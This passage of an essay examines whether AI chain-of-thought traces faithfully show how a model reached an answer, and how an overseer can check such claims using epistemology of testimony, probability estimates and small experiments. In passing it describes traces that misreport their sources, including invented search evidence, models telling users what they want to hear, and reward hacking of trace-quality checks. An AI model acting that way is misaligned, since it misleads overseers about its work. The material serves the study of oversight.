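A model that favors an answer early may still be checking it. Boppana and colleagues found that changes of mind in a trace, such as backtracking, occurred almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift, which suggests that the expressions of doubt were usually real. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also warns against treating every unnecessary trace as misleading. It found that models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, while unfaithful traces were more common when the belief was weak.

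Still, traces seem more dependable when a model can't do a task without them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends treating a trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that strain the model's memory or require planning than as an account of its reasoning. If a model cannot hold the intermediate results internally, it has to write them down, where a reader can see them. For example, the models that Balesni and colleagues taught about fictional couples could give the birthplace of Russ's spouse only after writing that the spouse was Hay.

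A trace for a single date is therefore weak evidence of where the date came from. The model may have had the year before it wrote anything, and any argument it then wrote may have played no part. The comparison of Pennington with Berners-Lee is only slightly better evidence, because leading models can often combine two facts without writing anything. But models do little better than chance without a trace on questions that link four facts, so a model that writes out all four and gets the answer right probably used them.

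This inference is not certain, because a long trace also gives a model more computation, as filler text does. A stronger test is to replace one of the four facts with a false one and see whether the model gives the answer that follows from the false fact. Even when the model needs the trace, some steps may not affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which damaging a step no longer affected the answer after about 70–85% of the trace.

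### Mistaking the source of a memory

People also make mistakes about where their beliefs came from. Viewers of Strickland and Keil's incomplete videos, for example, often reasonably inferred that the man had kicked the ball, but thought they had seen him do it. Conversely, a student who once read the solution to a puzzle may later believe she has just worked it out.

The model that misplaced the Krebs cycle apparently made something like the student's mistake, since its trace presented a memorized answer as the result of reasoning. A model that writes "I recall that it was 2018" when it is guessing from the dates of similar honors would be making the viewers' mistake. This comparison is only about outputs and doesn't assume that the model experiences remembering.

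People can avoid some of these mistakes because memories of real events are usually more detailed than memories of daydreams. Details in a model's trace are a poor guide to where an answer came from, because models readily invent them, as gpt-oss-20b did in its long traces.

People often can't remember where they learned a fact long ago, such as where Lincoln was assassinated. Someone asked for her source might guess that it was a school book, and she could be wrong about that even though she is right about Lincoln. A model asked where it learned the year of Pennington's induction can also only guess if it has to rely on its weights. It may name a website because such a fact would normally appear there.

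A trace can also mention a source that the model never consulted. Gekhman and colleagues found plans for web searches in traces. These plans are harmless by themselves, but if a model that ran no search then writes that the search results confirm 2018 as the answer, it is reporting evidence that does not exist. An outsider can conclusively check this kind of claim about where an answer came from, because the software running the model can record whether a search took place.

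### What a reader can still learn

A written trace shows which statements the model had in its context when it answered, whether or not the answer depended on them. It may leave out other facts that the model used.

A reader can also find false steps without knowing what caused the answer. The claim that most of the Krebs cycle takes place between the membranes is false, as any biology textbook will show. The answer might have been right for some other reason, but without that claim the trace contains almost no support for it. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. In their experiment, though, a reader sometimes needed two traces to find the fault. The argument that "south of" means little between continents looks merely odd until the reader sees that the same model had just compared the same two places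 by hemisphere in another trace.

If the steps are sound, the reader may gain a belief based on evidence, which the model lacked. Miss Not could read out all the evidence against Mansour to a friend who had missed the trial. The friend could then base a belief in his guilt on that evidence, even though Miss Not's own belief is not based on it. A reader who looks up the two dates in the trace about Pennington and Berners-Lee is in the friend's position.

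## How an overseer should judge a claim reached by reasoning

An overseer is a person or system responsible for deciding whether to believe a model's output or act on it. Sometimes the overseer can check the reasoning and no longer has to trust the model. Often, as with the year of Pennington's induction, the overseer has only the model's statement to rely on. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for learning from what someone says, and their debates about it are much like their debates about memory.

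### Learning from a source that does not know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the transmission view that a listener can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. Supporters of this view, which is the bucket-brigade picture again, often defend it by comparing testimony to memory. If the view is right and models know nothing, nobody can gain knowledge just by taking a model's word.

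Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a fourth-grade teacher who believes in creationism on faith. She accepts that the evidence favors evolution and thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable sources, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella does not know this, because she does not believe it, but her students seem to learn it from her.

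Paul Faulkner replies that somebody earlier in the chain, such as a biologist, did know it. Carter and Nickel answer in *On Testimony and Transmission* with a case in which nobody did. A religious physicist detects a particle whose existence is strong evidence against his faith. Two equally religious physicists repeat the experiment, get the same result and recommend the paper for publication. None of the three believes the result, and neither does Stella, who teaches it to her physics class. The students still seem to know that the particle exists. The case is far-fetched, but it suggests that the experiments support the students' belief whether or not anyone before them believed the result.

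If so, a model's lack of beliefs would not stop people from learning from it. But Stella had consulted good sources, and an overseer needs some reason to think that a model's output is similarly well supported. Robert Audi worries that if Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false, her students are merely lucky that it required something true. A model that gives whatever answer a user seems to want has the same fault, even when the answer is right.

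The listener can be at fault too. In another of Lackey's cases, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes everything Kevin tells him. Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, but Quinn would have believed him even given overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying, so Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving. Likewise, an overseer who approves every output gains no knowledge from the true ones.

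### Testimony or an instrument reading

Some philosophers deny that models give testimony. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that asserting something means taking responsibility for it, which a machine cannot do. They borrow Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The squawk is evidence that something red is nearby, but the parrot is at most a measuring instrument and has not claimed anything. They conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it. That person need not understand how the machine works, since having seen it prove reliable over time may be enough. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also argues that present models cannot assert anything, because only something that can be a cooperative speaker can make assertions.

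If a model is an instrument, an overseer's trust in it must meet the same conditions as trust in a thermometer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, sets out Ernest Sosa's two conditions. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some basis for assuming so, such as a run of good results or other people's recommendation.

If a model's output is testimony, the requirements for believing it depend on a dispute between reductionists and non-reductionists. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Lackey argues against non-reductionism by imagining someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens and reads, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has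 no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be irrational to believe it.

A model that nobody has tested is in much the same position as the notebook. Thomas Reid, an early non-reductionist, held that we have a right to believe other people because they naturally tend to tell the truth and to sense when others aren't. We can't assume that a model shares that tendency just because it writes good English. So on both views, an overseer should judge a bare answer by the model's track record.

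The two views differ more over reasoning traces. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that theories of instruments assess a device's reliability but neglect the content of its verbal output. This omission is serious when the output is an argument, because a reader can assess an argument without trusting its source. An overseer can therefore treat a date given without reasoning as an instrument reading and assess a derivation as an argument. Someone who has checked the derivation can also take responsibility for its conclusion, which should satisfy Sparrow and Flenady.

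### Four kinds of claim

The sentence "Pennington joined the Hall in 2018" reads the same whether a model looked the year up, recalled it, derived it or guessed it. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* points out that readers may have good reason to treat identical texts differently if different processes produced them. Within one answer, a model might look up the year of the induction, recall the year of Pennington's death and derive how long she had been dead by then, so an overseer has to classify each claim separately.

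A search can supply evidence that the model's weights lack, but the overseer should check that the search took place, that the page contains the claim, and that it concerns the right person and event. For example, a page might give the year the Hall announced an induction, when the ceremony took place a year later. A claim that passes these checks may still be wrong, because the page itself may be wrong. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI generates all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. If a model finds a page that another model wrote from memory, the search adds little evidence, so it is worth tracing a date back to a record made at the time.

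The reliability of a recalled claim depends on the texts the model learned it from and on how accurately the model reproduces them, and the overseer usually sees neither. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Ted Mark proposes treating a model's output as an indirect report of what some authority would say. On his account, a reader is justified in believing the output if a real authority on the subject has asserted the claim, the model reports it reliably, and the reader has good reason to think the model is reliable. This account suits recalled claims and explains why a fluent reasoning trace adds little support for them. A well-written paragraph about Pennington's career does not show who gave the year of her induction, or whether anyone did. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that models preserve the general features of human testimony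 better than they preserve who said something or what reasons there were to doubt it.

The overseer therefore needs to confirm the claim with a source outside the model, such as the Hall's own list of inductees. Once she has found Pennington on the list, the list is her reason for believing the claim, and she has used the model's answer only to decide what to look for. The check also adds one more result to the model's record on questions of this kind.

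Mark's account doesn't fit derived claims, because there may be no authority who ever asserted them. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that models reliably transmit information that people have already justified. People may have justified a derived claim's premises but not its conclusion. The overseer has to check the premises and the steps separately. Each premise is a looked-up, recalled, derived or guessed claim, and needs the check for its kind. For each step, she has to ask whether its conclusion could be false, or at least unlikely, if the premises were true. If both the premises and the steps pass, she can accept the conclusion without relying on the model. If only the steps pass, she knows only that the conclusion holds if the premises do, and if only the premises pass, she has no reason yet to believe the conclusion.

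A guess may draw on general patterns, but it has no basis that singles out the answer. The overseer should therefore ask how often the model's guesses of that kind are true. Even if the overseer checks 100 similar guesses and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. That record also describes the group rather than the particular guess, and an unusual case may not belong to the group. In another abstract for the UC Irvine conference, Nikolaj Pedersen argues that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they could too easily have been false. Pedersen points to image classifiers that make bizarre mistakes after someone alters a picture in ways people can't see.

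A guess can still be valuable if it helps people decide where to look. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, imagines a medical AI that suggests a rare illness, Stiff-Person Syndrome, to explain symptoms that have puzzled a patient's doctors for years. It recommends an antibody test, and the doctors go on to confirm the diagnosis. Baggio compares the system to Stella and argues that it generates knowledge without having any. That seems too generous. Before the test, the doctors had reason to trust the suggestion only as far as the system's record supported it. The test result then gave them evidence that would have been equally good if the suggestion had come from a coin toss.

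### A worked example

Suppose a model writes that Pennington died in 1952 and was inducted into the Hall in 2018, and concludes that she had been dead for 66 years by then. The model recalls the two years and derives the conclusion from them. Suppose also that, on questions like these, it gives the right year of death 96% of the time and the right year for an award 70% of the time, and subtracts correctly 99% of the time. These figures are invented, but an overseer could estimate real ones by asking the model similar questions with known answers.

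She would need separate estimates for the two kinds of date. Elizabeth Fricker similarly argues against treating all human testimony as equally reliable. Most people are very accurate about what music they like and less accurate about politics, so a single figure for a person's reliability would be misleading.

If mistakes in the three parts are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.96 × 0.70 × 0.99, or 66.5%. Two mistakes might cancel out and leave the right answer, but this adds at most 1.5 percentage points. The claim is therefore less reliable than its weakest part. The table shows how likely all three parts are to be right after the overseer confirms some of them from a source that is never wrong.

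| Confirmed | Chance that all three parts are right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.5% |
| The subtraction | 67.2% |
| The year of death | 69.3% |
| The year of induction | 95.0% |
| Both years | 99.0% |

Confirming one part of a claim divides the chance that the whole claim is right by that part's reliability, so it is usually best to start with the weakest part, which here is the year of induction. The subtraction is the easiest part to check and the only one that looks like reasoning, but checking it barely raises that chance. Looking up the year helps even if the model got it wrong, which will happen 30% of the time, because the overseer can redo the subtraction with the right year. The corrected claim also has a 95% chance of being right.

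Checking an easy premise can also reveal something about a harder one, however, because mistakes may not be independent. The model could have confused Pennington with another chemist and got both years wrong. If that is the only way it gets the year of death wrong, confirming that year rules out the confusion and raises the chance that the year of induction is right from 70% to about 73%. If the year of death is wrong, the year of induction must be wrong too.

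The overseer can also make the claim more likely to be true, without looking anything up, by making it less precise. Suppose the year of induction the model gives is within two years of the truth 90% of the time, and the year of death 98% of the time. When both are that close, the true gap is between 62 and 70 years, so the claim that Pennington had been dead for more than 60 years is at least 87% likely to be true (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99).

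### Tests that help to classify a claim

A model's description of how it reached an answer is unreliable, so an overseer may have to run small experiments to find out whether the model worked out a claim by reasoning or recalled it.

One check is to ask the question again with reasoning turned off, though some models don't let users do this. If the model keeps answering 66, it did not need the written steps, but it may have stored the answer, derived it internally or guessed it. If it now gives different answers, the reasoning mattered, but it may only have improved the model's recall, which even the words "Let me think." can do. It also helps to ask about each of the two years separately. A model that reliably gives both years but can produce the gap only with written steps has probably derived it. Answers vary by chance, so each question needs several attempts.

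An overseer who asks a model the same question twice should compare the premises as well as the answers. One trace might subtract 1952 from 2018 and another 1953 from 2019. Both give 66, but at least one has its facts wrong. Nick Leonard describes two detectives who each say that exactly one person robbed a restaurant. Each has excellent evidence, but against a different suspect. Leonard thinks that someone who hears only their shared conclusion is justified in believing it. But an overseer who can read both traces can see the conflict, so she should look up the years.

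Another experiment is to supply only the facts that the trace lists, leaving out any statement that gives the answer away, as Gekhman and colleagues did. An overseer who doesn't know the correct answer can remove only statements that give away the model's answer. If a fresh copy of the model, with reasoning off, now reaches the same answer, the listed facts were enough to produce it. But they may have either implied the answer or merely prompted the model to recall it.

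Replacing the names with invented ones can help separate these possibilities. A model can still use the two years to work out how long "Person A" had been dead, because the answer follows from them. But if the trace had only listed facts about Pennington's career and then stated the year of her induction, the same facts about Person A would not lead to 2018. This test can mislead when the name is itself evidence. The guess that Mildred Kowalski was born before 1940 depended partly on her first name, so changing it would make a reasonable inference look baseless.

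The overseer can also remove one premise and see whether the answer changes. If she deletes the year of death and the model can no longer give the gap, the answer probably depended on that year. If the answer stays the same, the premise may have been irrelevant, but the model may also have filled it in again from its weights. Changing the year to a false one avoids this problem unless the model silently corrects it. Premises can also be redundant. If a trace gives Pennington's year of death as well as her date of birth and age at death, the model can still work out the gap without the year of death or without the
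other two facts, but removing all three would make the answer worse.

### Rewarding supported steps

Developers could try to make traces more trustworthy by rewarding models in training for steps with good factual support, which Gekhman and colleagues suggested but did not test. This reward would encourage models to state premises that an overseer can check, but it could also encourage them to write steps that only look well supported.

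If the reward is the percentage of a trace's factual statements that are true, a trace with three true statements and one false one scores 75%. Adding 16 true but irrelevant statements about refrigeration raises the score to 95%, even though the answer may depend on the false statement. If any false statement reduces the reward to zero, the model will do better to leave out doubtful premises and give only the conclusion. If the checker only confirms that cited pages exist, the model may learn to cite real pages that don't support its claims.

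A simple model of Iizuka's shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and let *b* be the probability that a reader judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that an accepted output is true is then

ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a source is right 60% of the time and a reader judges its outputs correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of what she accepts is true. A reader who can't tell true outputs from false ones judges correctly half the time, so only 60% of what she accepts is true. If training raises the source's accuracy to 65% but makes false outputs so convincing that the first reader judges correctly only 70% of the time, the share of what she accepts that is true falls from 93% to 81%, even though the source has become more accurate.

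A better reward would count a true statement only if the answer depends on it, which developers could test by removing or changing the statement and seeing whether the answer changes. The checker should also compare each claim with the page it cites, and should not rely on weights like the model's, because it might then approve mistakes it shares with the model. Developers could reward a model for labeling its guesses, so that it has less reason to invent support for them. They should also keep some checks out of training, because a model may learn to satisfy any check that earns a reward, in which case only the checks kept out will show whether its traces have improved.

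### When the overseer cannot check a premise

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) holds that people should rely on an output only if they can in practice inspect, interpret and contest its basis. A readable trace does not guarantee that they can. An overseer can understand the statement that Pennington joined the Hall in 2018, but can't contest it without access to a record of inductions.

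An overseer may not need to check the year Pennington was inducted into the Hall. If the question is whether the Hall honored her during her lifetime, the answer is no whatever the year, because she died in 1952 and the Hall began in 1973. An overseer should therefore see whether other plausible values for a premise would change the answer before spending effort on checking it.

If the conclusion depends on the premise, the overseer may be able to check something else that would be true if the premise were. If Pennington joined the Hall in 2018, newspapers from that year may mention it, and the list of 2019 inductees should not include her. Finding Pennington on the 2019 list would refute the premise, but her absence would support it only slightly, because she could have joined in any other year. Marchal and colleagues make this openness to refutation one of their requirements for trustworthy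 AI.

When no such check is possible, the overseer can accept the claim conditionally: Pennington had been dead for 66 years *if* she joined the Hall in 2018. To drop the "if," the overseer has to rely on the model's record with such dates, and whether that record is good enough depends on how the claim will be used. Suppose it will go on a plaque, where a wrong figure would do ten times as much harm as a right one would do good. The overseer should then be at least 91% sure of the figure before using it. The unchecked claim in the example, at 66.5%, falls well short, but the claim with a confirmed year of induction, at 95%, is good enough.

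Sparrow and Flenady warn that people may end up unfairly responsible for a machine's claims that they had no way to verify. This could easily happen to an overseer who approves an answer as a whole. She can avoid it by recording which premises she checked and how, and passing the rest on as unchecked.
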